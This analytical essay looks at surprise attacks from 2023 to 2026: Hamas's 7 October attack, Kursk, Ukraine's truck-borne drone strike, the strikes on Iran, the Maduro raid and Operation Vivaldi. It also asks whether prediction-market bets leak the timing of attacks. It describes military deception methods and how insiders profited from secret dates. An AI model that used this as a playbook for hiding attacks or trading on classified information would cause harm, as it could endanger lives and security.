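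The attackers also avoided ordinary behaviour that might have given them away. Israeli ministers who knew about the plan signed secrecy agreements and had orders not to make visible preparations, such as buying food for the emergency command centres before the weekend. Some officials shopped only after the war had begun. When people asked about the timing, officials said that the attack would not happen on Friday, which was true. Israel's security cabinet formally approved the attack early on Saturday morning. Al Majalla adds that the attackers moved the strike forward once they had confirmed that the meeting was going ahead. This is consistent with the Reuters account if planners chose the day weeks in advance and left the hour open. In that case, even a spy who had read the plan would not have known the exact hour of the attack.

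Outside observers who expected a war were also wrong about its form. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, lists the scale of the bombing and how early it killed Khamenei among the surprises. Before the attack, it was unclear whether the Americans would try to kill him. Aircraft on a ramp could equally have been there for a short raid on nuclear sites.

Israeli officials fairly described the result as a tactical surprise but not a strategic one. People had publicly discussed the possibility of war for months, and Iran's response suggests that it had used the time to prepare. It had set up more than one chain of command for launching missiles, so it began to fire back soon after losing its leaders. But it couldn't launch 30 to 50 missiles at once because Israeli drones over Iran were hunting the launchers.

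It is hard to explain why Khamenei, with weeks of warning, was in the most predictable place he could have been. Al Majalla suggests that he had no obviously safe alternative. The opening Israeli strike of the 2025 war had hit a bunker, so going underground may have seemed dangerous. Iranian leaders also knew that the Israelis had penetrated their communications, which pushed them towards meeting in person. Warning helps a country only if it has a good way to respond, and Iran's enemies had spent years removing its good options.

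## Operations that still came as a surprise

By February 2026 the American aircraft around Iran were public knowledge, and only the hour, target and scale of the attack came as a surprise. Sceptics think attackers can often hide more than that. A force may be too small to notice or have an innocent reason to be where it is, or the attacker may deliberately mislead observers. Seven operations between October 2023 and September 2026 surprised their targets in at least one of these ways. Much of the information about them comes from the attackers, who tend to make their secrecy sound clever, so records that outsiders made at the time deserve more weight.

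### Hamas rehearsed on video

On 12 September 2023, 25 days before it attacked Israel, Hamas posted a two-minute video of an exercise called Strong Pillar. Fighters blew a hole in a copy of the border gate, drove through in pickup trucks and moved building by building through a full-scale mock-up of an Israeli town, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hamas practiced in plain sight, posting video of mock attack* (2023). A CNN analysis of metadata from Hamas training videos, carried by ABC17 News, showed that the group had sometimes held footage for over a year before releasing it. One clip showed fighters practising paraglider assaults. Ali Baraka, a senior Hamas official, said preparations for the attack took two years.

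An Israeli army inquiry later put the first wave of the Hamas-led attack on 7 October 2023 at more than 1,000 fighters and the total number of attackers that day at about 5,000.

According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, BBC journalists found the training sites after the attack by comparing the videos with satellite images. One site was a mock settlement in northern Gaza, near the Erez border crossing. Some sites were visible in the background of a promotional video the United Nations published in December 2022. The team used headbands and badges to identify at least five other armed groups that had trained with Hamas. All of this material was available before 7 October, and change-detection software could probably have found the mock settlement when Hamas built it. But finding it would have added little, because Israeli intelligence already had a copy of the plan and didn't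 believe it.

The exercises looked routine because, as with Egypt's before the 1973 war, earlier ones had not led to an attack. Hamas and its allies had held Strong Pillar exercises each December from 2020 to 2022. The 2023 exercise came in September, three months early. A careful analyst might have noticed the change, though three earlier dates make a weak baseline.

Hamas also misled Israel about where it would attack. The Times of Israel's *Hamas led Israel to believe it planned attacks in West Bank* reports that the attackers disabled radio towers and radar sites once they were through the wall. This probably kept Israeli commanders from seeing how large the attack was. The tactic resembles the simplest form of the "window of opacity" that Garnier and Néron-Bancel recommended a few months later. The window needed to last only a few hours because half the defenders were away.

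### Kursk, August 2024

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region across a stretch of border thinly held by conscripts and border guards. Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin the next day that up to 1,000 soldiers had attacked. Thousands more followed, and within a week Ukraine's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported control of about 1,000 square kilometres.

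Ukrainian officers later told reporters that parts of their brigades had moved to the neighbouring Sumy region on the pretext of training and collecting new equipment. In one brigade, senior officers learned the real purpose three days before the operation and ordinary soldiers one day before. Russia had opened an offensive towards Kharkiv in May, and Ukrainian officials were warning that Sumy might be next, so anyone who spotted extra troops near the border had good reason to think they were there to defend it.

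Some Russians did see the attack coming. Andrei Gurulyov, a retired general who sits in the Russian parliament, said that the military leadership had received a report about a month before the attack that Ukrainian forces were gathering, and that the instruction from above was not to panic. According to captured documents that the Guardian later described, Russian units near the border had worried about an incursion for months. If these accounts are right, the warning failed because leaders did not heed it.

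As in Gaza, the advantage faded once the defender responded. Russia had retaken most of the ground by March 2025.

### Drones in the backs of trucks

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 is the clearest example of an operation with a small signature. The Ukrainian security service, the SBU, smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins carried on ordinary trucks. The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. Near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control and the drones took off. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, far beyond the range of any weapon Russia expected Ukraine to use against it.

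President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and came a year, six months and nine days after planning began. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about ten were destroyed. Within days, public satellite images partly settled the dispute by showing burned-out bombers on the tarmac.

They could not have revealed the attack beforehand, because from above the trucks looked like any others.

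The targets, on the other hand, were hard to hide, because strategic bombers are big and anyone could buy pictures of where they stood. Russia had tried to make such pictures misleading. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* mentions exact silhouettes of bombers painted on runways. Russian crews had also laid car tyres on the wings of real aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on a wing make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. These tricks may work against a missile that compares a stored image with its camera's view. They did not help much against drones with human pilots, who could see a real bomber through the camera. The SBU said that drones that lost the signal switched to AI and followed a planned route to the target, so machine learning had a minor part in the attack.

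### Israel's opening attack on Iran

Israel could not rely on a small force when it attacked Iran twelve days later. In the first hours of 13 June 2025, about 200 Israeli aircraft struck roughly 100 targets. The strikes killed the chief of Iran's armed forces, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the head of its missile force. Mossad agents, from Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled drones and other weapons into Iran to attack air defences and missile launchers from inside the country. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

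Even 200 aircraft had a small visible signature because, as in 1967, they flew from their home bases.

The public did have some warning, most of it from Washington. On 11 June the United States ordered non-essential staff out of its Baghdad embassy and allowed military families to leave bases in the region. News reports said Israel might be about to strike. An account on X uses Google Maps to track how busy pizza restaurants near the Pentagon are, and about an hour before the first explosions it reported a huge surge. This is the same kind of data as the traffic jam the Middlebury students found in 2022, but without a military unit nearby to give it meaning. The account often reports busy evenings, and most have nothing to do with war.

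Iran discounted the signs mainly because of events scheduled for mid-June. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June, and Israeli officials let it be known that two of Netanyahu's closest aides would see the American envoy first. Netanyahu's son was to marry on 16 June. Iranian officials later told The New York Times that they had expected no attack before the talks and had taken the reports for pressure to make concessions. The missile force's leaders met at a base in Tehran despite an instruction to avoid such gatherings, and were killed there. The tactical surprise in February 2026 followed the same pattern.

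### Bombers flying west and bombers flying east

The American strike of 22 June 2025 was probably the first large operation to deceive observers through public flight trackers. Just after midnight on 21 June, American time, B-2 stealth bombers took off from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. Seven flew east, refuelled several times and used their radios as little as possible. Others flew west over the Pacific. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the western group was a decoy known to "an extremely small number of planners", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025).

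Flight watchers focused on the western group. TWZ's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii* describes a line of refuelling tankers across the Pacific that operated as though supporting a large formation, when there may have been only two bombers. Anonymous officials told several news outlets that the B-2s were going to Guam. The Fiji Times' *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out*, a Reuters report, notes that experts thought the aircraft might be moving into position in case President Trump decided to strike. The White House had said two days earlier that he would decide within two weeks, so bombers heading to Guam seemed to confirm that there was still time.

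TWZ states as fact that the Pentagon designed the ruse for the open-source community. Caine's briefing confirms the decoy but not its intended audience. Hunterbrook, an American news start-up, cites a Pentagon statement to the Wall Street Journal that the westbound aircraft were deliberately noisy, which supports TWZ's account. Iran had no radar over the Pacific, so a noisy flight there would have been of little use unless someone else was listening. The ruse also fooled Guam's government. The Marianas Business Journal reported that the government later announced the bombers had never been coming.

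Hunterbrook came closest to seeing through the deception. Its reporter Blake Spendley noticed that eight tankers had left a base in Oklahoma in formation. He then found a recording of an air traffic controller clearing one of them to refuel a flight with the call sign MYTEE21, which B-2s had used before. A resident of Warsaw, Missouri, had also posted on Facebook that nine B-2s had just flown over, heading due east. Hunterbrook reported both the westbound and eastbound flights at about 1 a.m., more than 17 hours before the first bomb fell. By midday the story was leading the New York Times, but most coverage followed the bombers flying west.

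A Facebook post by a man in Warsaw who had watched the sky was better evidence than the signs pointing to Guam, although it looked weaker. A stranger's post is easy to dismiss, and his count of the bombers was off by two from the official figure of seven, but nobody planning the deception was involved in it. The tankers' transponders, the radio call and the helpful officials all came from one government, and a single decision could produce all three. If a sign is four times as likely when the bombers are really going to Guam as when Guam is a cover story, three independent signs of this kind would raise even odds to 64 to 1 in favour of Guam. Because these three were not independent, together they were worth little more than one sign, or 4 to 1.

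Aircrews can switch off their ADS-B signal to hide, but they can also leave it on deliberately to be seen. There was also evidence against Guam as the destination. About 30 American tankers had crossed the Atlantic eastwards a few days earlier, visible on the same websites, and TWZ remarks that Guam made little sense as a destination at the time.

A cautious Iranian commander could have ignored the bombers' reported direction and ordered a one-night alert, which would have taken little effort. The news established that B-2s were in the air, and the flight from Missouri to Iran takes about 18 hours, so the earliest possible attack was at around 2 a.m. on Sunday in Iran. The first bombs fell on the Fordow enrichment plant at 2:10.

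It is unclear whether an alert would have changed much. Caine said that Iranian fighters did not take off and that he knew of no shots at the bombers. But Israel had been destroying Iranian air defences for nine days, which he acknowledged had helped the Americans. Over 125 American aircraft took part, some flying ahead of the bombers as further decoys. Iran had also made some use of its general warning. Satellite images from 19 June showed a line of cargo trucks outside the tunnels at Fordow, though not what they were moving.

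Even most members of Congress did not know about the strike in advance, according to PBS. Pilots had practised it for years, according to retired general Mark Weatherington (quoted in The Aviationist, 2025), so a well-informed observer of B-2 training would have seen nothing new in the days before.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had more warning than any of the other targets. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* lists Washington's steps, almost all of them public. In August 2025 Washington raised the bounty for his arrest to $50 million. It then sent warships, aircraft and marines, attacked boats it accused of carrying drugs, announced that it had authorized the CIA to operate in Venezuela, and declared a blockade. Trump also repeatedly threatened strikes on Venezuelan soil (Finley, Toropin and Garcia Cano, 2026, *A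 timeline of U.S. military escalation against Venezuela leading to Maduro's capture*).

Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Washington time on 2 January 2026. About 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases on land and at sea, and the helicopters reached Maduro's compound in Caracas at 2:01 a.m. local time, two and a quarter hours after the order. That interval is shorter than the three-hour missile loading in the earlier coverage example, so a satellite passing every 12 hours would probably have missed it. The ground force was small, at more than 200 special operations troops according to CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*. They were back over the sea with Maduro by 3:29 a.m. Washington time.

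The hidden preparation was also small. A CIA team had been in the country since August, learning Maduro's habits. Modern War Institute cites reports that the CIA had recruited someone in his inner circle and that agents had placed jammers and other equipment before the aircraft arrived. Special forces trained in a replica of his house. According to a CNN report published by KVIA, preparations for the raid itself began in mid-December, well after the warships had arrived for what looked like a campaign of pressure or bombing. Small Wars Journal's *Operation Absolute Resolve* (2026) points out that the raid took place under a full moon, when a defender might expect helicopters to stay away.

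The presence of the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which flew the troops in, was a better clue than all the warships. The regiment specialises in night raids and isn't needed to bomb an airfield, so its presence should have raised estimates of the odds of a raid. But the Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) notes that it had flown what the Pentagon called training missions near the Venezuelan coast in the preceding months. After months of flights without a raid, another flight was very weak evidence of a coming raid. The training was probably real, and it also led the Venezuelans to expect nothing from the flights.

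Caine said that the Americans kept tactical surprise as they approached the city, though the helicopters came under fire at the compound. CSIS criticises the Venezuelans for leaving air-defence vehicles undisguised in the open, where commercial images showed them in the days before the raid, even though their crews expected an attack. Open sources therefore revealed targets to the attacker but not the date of the raid to the defender. The only public trace of the date may have been some well-timed bets, over which American prosecutors later charged a soldier.

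MizarVision says on its website that it tracked the American escalation before the raid "months in advance". Analysts interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer were sceptical of such firms and pointed out that the raid had caught Beijing off guard. One of them, the former CIA officer Dennis Wilder, thinks that Chinese intelligence was embarrassed and that the companies' boasts are one response to that. Maduro had received a Chinese envoy in Caracas only hours earlier, which is hard to explain if Beijing knew the raid was coming.

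Both accounts can be true. Anyone could watch the build-up from August onwards, and MizarVision's software may well have done so faster and in more detail than others. But the company could have followed the ships for months without knowing that the raid would come on 3 January, or that there would be a raid at all. It has not published a dated forecast from December that Maduro's capture was likely, which would strengthen its claim. Jing'an, the other Hangzhou company, says it tracked American B-52 bombers near Venezuela in October, but that doesn't show it foresaw the January raid either.

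### Ukraine's offensive near Lyman

The most instructive surprise of 2026 was Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near Lyman, a railway town in the Donetsk region. The 3rd Army Corps began to push Russian forces back there in late May, but its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, kept quiet about the offensive until 15 September. According to Freedman's *Operation Vivaldi* (2026), preparations had begun in March.

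An outsider spotted the operation almost at once. Orest Zoh (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua that the French analyst Clément Molin was tracking Russian air strikes in early June when he noticed craters from Russian glide bombs near the village of Nove. Official maps showed the area as Russian-occupied, but Russia would not bomb its own troops, so he concluded that Ukrainians were there. Molin checked this with other analysts who work out where battlefield photographs were taken, and they agreed. These analysts then stopped publishing anything about the area.

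Zoh, following the commentator Michael Nacke, says that well-known Russian mappers such as Rybar, who supply information to the defence ministry, rarely check footage themselves and mostly copy Western results. So when the Western mappers went quiet, the Russian maps stayed as they were. On 1 September Putin spoke of the town of Sviatohirsk as captured, when even the cautious official Ukrainian map put the front at least ten kilometres east of it.

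Zoh and Nacke both enjoy mocking the Russians, so their accounts may be biased, and an army has its own soldiers and drones to tell it where the enemy is. False reports from Russian officers and the loss of Russian drone coverage probably did more damage here. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian milbloggers blame false reports as Ukraine advances near Lyman* (2026) describes an argument among Russian war correspondents about officers who reported successes that had not happened. Rose (2026), in *An Overture to Victory*, says that the corps received two extra drone brigades, cut the supply routes behind the front and drove Russia's best drone unit, Rubicon, out of the sector, leaving the Russians nearly blind before the main assault. The claim about Rubicon comes from the corps itself.

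Little of the operation was visible from above, too. The troops advanced about a kilometre at a time, unlike in the failed push of 2023, according to *Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive* (Axe, 2026). Unmanned ground vehicles did part of the fighting, supply and evacuation, according to commanders in *Must-read* (Revishvili, 2026), so there were fewer trucks and people for an observer to count. Estimates of the ground regained range from 125 square kilometres, which Zelensky gave at the end of September, to 277 in RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive* (2026), from November. If the true figure for mid-September was 250, the advance averaged a little over two square kilometres a day. Freedman warns against imagining a sudden breakthrough, and thinks Russian self-deception added to what the Ukrainians did.

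In the other cases the attacker hid from open-source analysts or lied to them, but here the analysts found the attack and kept it to themselves. DeepState, the open-source map of the front that most Ukrainians consult, also left the gains off, and one of its founders, Roman Pohorilyi, explained why to Radio Svoboda. Few of these analysts are neutral, and there is no reason why they should be, but a Russian officer who treated their maps as a public service was relying on his enemy's supporters. He could have found the offensive himself by ordering the same satellite images in June and looking for Russian craters.

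Other Ukrainian strikes later in 2026 were surprises only in a limited sense. In November a cruise missile brought down the Kerch road bridge to Crimea (Belderson 2026, *The Under Reported War Issue 57*), which Russia had defended against such attacks for four years. The same month, Kyiv said it had sunk a Russian warship off Libya.

### Attacks that were exposed

Cases in which open sources exposed an attack early enough to spoil it are much harder to find. The best candidate is Ukraine's counteroffensive of June 2023. Russia had spent the winter digging trenches and laying mines across the Zaporizhzhia region, and analysts mapped the lines from free satellite images. Leaked American documents listed the brigades that Ukraine was equipping. Nearly every commentator correctly expected an attack towards Melitopol. The Ukrainians broke through only a small part of the Russian defences, partly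 because the attack had been exposed, but also because they lacked air cover and had too little equipment for clearing mines. Geography did the most to give the attack away, as Melitopol was the obvious objective.

Exposure does not always stop an attack. In October 2024, two leaked American intelligence documents appeared on a Telegram channel friendly to Iran. The classified documents used satellite images to describe Israel's preparations for a strike on Iran. Israel attacked eight days later and lost no aircraft. The documents were about as good as imagery analysis gets, but Iran already knew that an attack was coming.

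A warning can also come too early. On 30 April 2025 Pakistan's information minister said there was credible intelligence that India would attack within 24 to 36 hours, in revenge for a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. India did not strike until 7 May. Shrivastav (2026) reports in *Operation Sindoor Declassified* that the planners kept the date on a slip of paper and hid it from military families, and that the head of the air force staged a flight to protect the secret. India had also announced a nationwide civil defence drill for 7 May, which suggested that the fighting would come after it. The Pakistani air force was nonetheless ready and shot down several Indian aircraft. The warning was less than a week early, and Pakistan was able to stay alert for that long.

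### Attacks that never happened

The seven operations described here are on the list because they surprised someone, so they show that surprise is still possible but not how often attempts succeed. The list omits attacks that planners called off.

In one of the few known cases, a German aircraft came down in Belgium in January 1940 carrying parts of the plan to invade the Low Countries. Because the plan had been exposed, Hitler postponed the invasion, and his generals replaced the plan with one that sent the main force through the Ardennes. That attack, in May, surprised the French more badly than the original plan would have.

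The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose 100 surprise attacks are planned in each of two periods, and watchers expose 50 of them in the first and 80 in the second. Suppose also that every attack that stays hidden goes ahead and surprises its target, and that no exposed attack does.

| Plans exposed | Exposed plans called off | Attacks carried out | Attacks that surprise | Apparent success rate |
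|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| 80 | 64 | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

In the first two rows, attackers call off 80% of the plans that the enemy exposes, and the apparent success rate is far above the true one. In the last two, they always realise that they have been found out and call off the attack, so every recorded attempt at surprise succeeds, however good the watchers become. This effect could partly explain Gat's finding that every 20th-century attempt at surprise succeeded. The number of attacks is more informative, since it falls from 50 to 20. But wars are rare and start for many reasons, so nobody could confidently attribute such a fall to satellites.

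The raid on Caracas could easily never have happened, leaving no surprise to record. According to Trump, it nearly took place four days earlier, but bad weather stopped it. Caine said the troops had sat ready over Christmas and New Year. Several of Trump's advisers told Axios that they had preferred throughout for Maduro to step down. If he had done so in December, the warships would now look like a successful bluff, and the replica house and the CIA team might still be secret.

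## Bets and market prices as leaks of timing

Block Scholes' *Did Polymarket traders call the US airstrikes on Iran in advance?* (2026) describes accounts that won large sums when the United States captured Maduro on 3 January. Many of them had first bet that he would be out by the end of 2025, and lost. Bad weather had delayed the raid on Caracas by several days, and those first bets would probably have won without the delay.

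No satellite could have photographed the planned date, but anyone who knew it could have placed a public bet on it. Believers in transparency hope that such signals will reveal what pictures of parked aircraft do not show. But a bet can help a defender only if it stands out from ordinary gambling while there is still time to react.

### How a bet on a date pays

On Polymarket, the exchange that has hosted most of the known suspicious trading, each contract has a Yes share and a No share. The winning share pays one dollar and the losing share pays nothing. Suppose Yes costs 10 cents. A stake of $1,000 buys 10,000 shares, which pay $10,000 if the event happens, for a profit of $9,000. A trader who gives the event a 10% chance expects to break even, because one win of $9,000 cancels nine losses of $1,000. A trader who knows that it will happen expects the whole $9,000. At a price of p dollars:

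Profit per dollar on a winning bet = (1 − p) ÷ p

A secret is therefore worth most when the public thinks the event unlikely, and naming an exact day makes almost any event unlikely. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), from a group that uses data to expose corruption, compares 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025:

| Period the contract covered | Contracts | Average price of Yes | Profit on a winning $1,000 bet |
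|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 34 | $0.10 | $9,000 |
| More than a day, up to a week | 8 | $0.25 | $3,000 |
| More than a week | 14 | $0.43 | $1,325 |

Knowing the day of an attack was worth almost seven times as much as knowing only that it would come within a longer period. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a stated date.

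In *Trading on Violence*, Rajiv Sethi explains why insiders prefer Polymarket to its American rival Kalshi. Kalshi has to verify its customers' identities. Polymarket does not know who its traders are but records every trade on a public ledger, which makes insider trading "easier to notice but harder to prevent". A foreign intelligence service can see the size, price and time of each bet, but not who placed it.

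### Evidence that some bettors knew

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir searched for insiders among nearly 50,000 accounts and more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of an account with a market on the bet's size relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the trader's usual bets, its profit, how soon before the event it came, and whether the trader bet only one way. They flagged 210,718 pairings, which won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance. They estimated the excess profit at about $143 million.

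It is less clear how much of this came from secrets. Profit was one of the five signs, so winners were more likely to be flagged. The flagged pairings also average more than four per account in the study, whereas a soldier with a secret would probably use it once or twice. The average excess profit was under $700 per pairing. Most of the flagged traders were probably just skilled or quick, with some real insiders among them. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they could not see anyone's full portfolio, where a winning bet may offset a losing one, and that they cannot rule out coincidence.

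The Anti-Corruption Data Collective used a simpler test. It defined a long shot as a bet of at least $2,500, placed within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win at most 35% of the time. It found 66,425 long shots across all Polymarket markets settled up to March 2026, and 14% of them won. The share was 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods.

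The bets behind the 52% are not independent. The American strike on Iran in February 2026 settled 18 open contracts as Yes at once, so a few events may account for much of the figure. A trader with no inside knowledge who thought the public was underrating the chance of war would have won on all of them. The Collective accepts that wrong prices can have this effect, so it also compared individual accounts. In markets decided by a small group, such as a military command, 18% of accounts won at least nine-tenths of their long shots, compared with 11% in markets decided by voters, where hardly anyone can know the result beforehand. That gap of seven percentage points is probably a better guide to the amount of inside knowledge than the 52%.

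In a later study, announced in *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the Collective tried to separate insiders from professionals. It looked for accounts that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long shots. It found 152 such accounts active in military markets, with more than $8 million in winnings. More than half had placed their first long shot within two days of opening the account, as one would expect of someone who joined to bet on secret information.

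However, choosing accounts by their results guarantees impressive results. If 1,000 strangers each made a single bet at a fair price of 30 cents, about 300 would finish with a perfect record. A more important finding for warning is that, around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, large traders and automated accounts moved heavily into positions that the specialised accounts had taken first. Copying pushes the price further, which makes a leak easier to see, whether it is real or false.

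### The night before the strike on Iran

In the hours before the attack of 28 February 2026, according to Mitts and Ofir, six new accounts bought Yes shares in a contract on whether the United States would strike Iran by that date. They paid as little as 10 cents a share and made about $1.2 million between them. One of them, Magamyman, made about $553,000. It placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

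Block Scholes, a research firm, looked at the 42 most profitable traders in three Iran markets. A new account stood out. It spent around $60,000 betting on several deadlines, made $468,000 and promptly withdrew the money. Betting on several dates suggests the trader knew roughly when the attack would come but not the day. Two other accounts had opened on the day of the attack.

Everyone on a list of top earners looks well informed, because the list leaves out the people who made similar bets and lost. The median account among the 42 was 39 days old and had traded in 98 markets, which seems to fit a regular gambler better than an officer with secret information. Sethi also points out that one person may have owned all six of the accounts that made $1.2 million, in which case their bets are a single leak and don't confirm each other.

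Some of the buyers may have had no inside information. On 27 February MizarVision published a picture of F-22s on an Israeli runway, and a 10-cent share is worth buying for anyone who thinks the odds are a little better than one in ten. But public information doesn't easily explain why someone would open a new account and stake tens of thousands of dollars on one date an hour or so before the missiles landed.

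### The June 2025 bets

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found similar bets before the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, Washington time. Polymarket had separate contracts for strikes by successive days. Traders placed 19 long-shot bets, worth $164,292 in total, on the contracts for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, mostly in the last hours before the bombing. Eight accounts made $1.8 million from these bets. Four of the eight sold almost none of their shares as the price rose, although most traders take some profit in case they are wrong. Prices on all three contracts jumped hours before the strike, while prices on the Thursday and Friday contracts had moved normally.

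The Collective argues that the timing was hard to anticipate because the Americans used decoys and long-range bombers. But news outlets reported the B-2s' departure early that morning, and any reader who allowed for the 18-hour flight could see that the bombs might fall on Saturday evening. Such a reader would have thought 35 cents too low a price. The June bets are therefore weaker evidence of a leak than the February bets, which were placed when no bombers were publicly known to be on their way.

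### Prosecutions and rules

If the prosecutors are right, some of the leaks were real. In February 2026 Israel charged a civilian and an army reservist with using classified information to bet on Polymarket in connection with the strikes on Iran in June 2025. In April American prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant who had helped plan the raid on Caracas. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls it the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market and gives his alleged profit as $409,881 from 13 trades. He had staked $33,934, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial opened in Manhattan on 7 December.

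The law was not written for such cases. Mitts and Ofir explain that the usual American rules on insider trading cover securities, and contracts on wars probably are not securities. Fraud charges may require that the stolen information had commercial value to its owner, and the date of a raid has little commercial value to an army. In October, Fisher (2026) reported in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that the judge was still weighing whether Van Dyke's bets counted as insider trading.

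A government can keep the date of an attack from most of its ministers, but it has to tell at least some of the people who carry it out. Any of them can place a bet from a phone, including a master sergeant or a reservist who does not choose the date.

CBS News' *Hegseth bans DoD personnel from using nonpublic info to bet* (2026) describes an October order by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that bans personnel from betting on nonpublic information, whether classified or not. *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information* (Stassis, 2026) reports Hegseth's warning that hostile intelligence services can follow such bets to anticipate American movements, targets and timing. The order adds little for someone like Van Dyke, who already had a duty to keep the raid secret, and its main use may be to remove any excuse for such bets.

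In June the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, proposed rules that would probably ban contracts on war, citing "extraordinary information leakage risks", according to Oyer (2026), in *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action*. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes the version that the commission approved in early December. The CFTC expects to reject nearly every contract that pays out directly on war, terrorism or assassination, but it will review each one individually over 90 days, and a contract may stay listed if the commission issues no order by then. Mitts and Ofir note that such regulation reaches only exchanges that register with the CFTC or that it can pursue abroad. Insiders could still bet on Polymarket's international site if it remained out of the commission's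 reach.

### What a watching government would have seen

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, provide the best test of whether prices give warning, because they started from events rather than from suspicious winners. Using all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026, they identified 208 geopolitical events with no public schedule and dated each by its first report on the web. One day before that report, the price of the most heavily traded contract was at least 50 cents for 56% of the events. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were public, the figure was 100%. Prices gave less warning of military strikes than of other events, with a median of 32 cents the day before. Across the 208 events, the share priced at 50 cents or more rose to 64% six hours ahead and 78% one minute ahead, though some of that late rise may reflect news reports that the researchers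 missed.

Prices were much better at showing whether an event would happen than when. Polymarket often lists one question with many deadlines (63 of them for an American strike on Iran), and comparing their prices separates the chance of the event from its timing. On 21 February 2026, Yes cost 75 cents for a strike by the end of the year and 20 cents for one by 28 February. Traders were therefore giving a 75% chance of a strike that year and, if one did come, a chance of 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27%, that it would come within the week. Across 282 such sets of deadlines, only about one-eighth of the information in prices concerned the date.

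The Iran contracts misjudged the date in both directions:

| When | Deadline for a strike | Price of Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 31 January | $0.78 | No |
| 30 January | 28 February | about $0.60 | Yes |
| 21 February | 28 February | $0.20 | Yes |
| 21 February | 31 March | $0.63 | Yes |
| One day before the strike | 28 February | $0.07 | Yes |
| 71 minutes before the news | 28 February | $0.17 | Yes |

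A price of 78 cents for a strike within 17 days corresponds to a risk of about 8% a day. By that measure, Iran's leaders had slightly more reason to cancel their meetings in mid-January than on the eve of the attack. The insiders raised the price from 7 cents to 17 or a little more, but at 17 cents traders still thought the chance of a strike by the deadline was only about one in six.

An Iranian officer watching the market could have seen Magamyman's first trade at about 8:30 a.m. in Tehran, roughly an hour before the missiles. That is enough time to empty a building, but not to ready an air force. He would have had to guess within minutes that the new buyers had inside information, then convince someone senior with evidence from a gambling site.

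It is harder to establish how often similar spikes are false alarms. Fan and colleagues found that 35 of the 180 contracts that expired unfulfilled in the 90 days before an event that eventually happened had closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day. This leaves out threatened attacks that never came, so the full number of false alarms must be higher. None of the studies includes a count of the times new accounts bought heavily and no attack followed. Leaks are difficult to measure even after the fact. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) reports an attempt on 18 Iran contracts, only one of which had enough data to complete the measurement.

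Fan and colleagues also tested whether purchases by new accounts, very large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing gave extra warning. Adding these purchases to current prices did not improve forecasts of whether an event would happen within one or three days. Magamyman could still have been an insider, because the researchers took their readings at midnight Universal Time, about six hours before the missiles hit Tehran, and a purchase at five in the morning would not have appeared in the last reading before the strike. An intelligence service that checked every minute might do better, but nobody has shown that it would.

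The same study suggests that prices have a more modest use as warnings. When prices across all the deadlines together implied at least a 50% chance of an event within a week, the event followed 44.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on an average day. These warnings caught fewer than one in five cases, but being right nearly half the time makes them good warnings. Prices on the later deadlines may also be one of the better sources for the prior probability, which is hard to get from forecasting models.

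### Bets meant to mislead

An article in the US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin*, which Fan and colleagues cite, proposes using prediction-market odds as early indicators of threats. An enemy who knows that an army follows these odds has a reason to manipulate them, just as the Pentagon sent conspicuous bombers towards Guam to mislead people who follow flight trackers.

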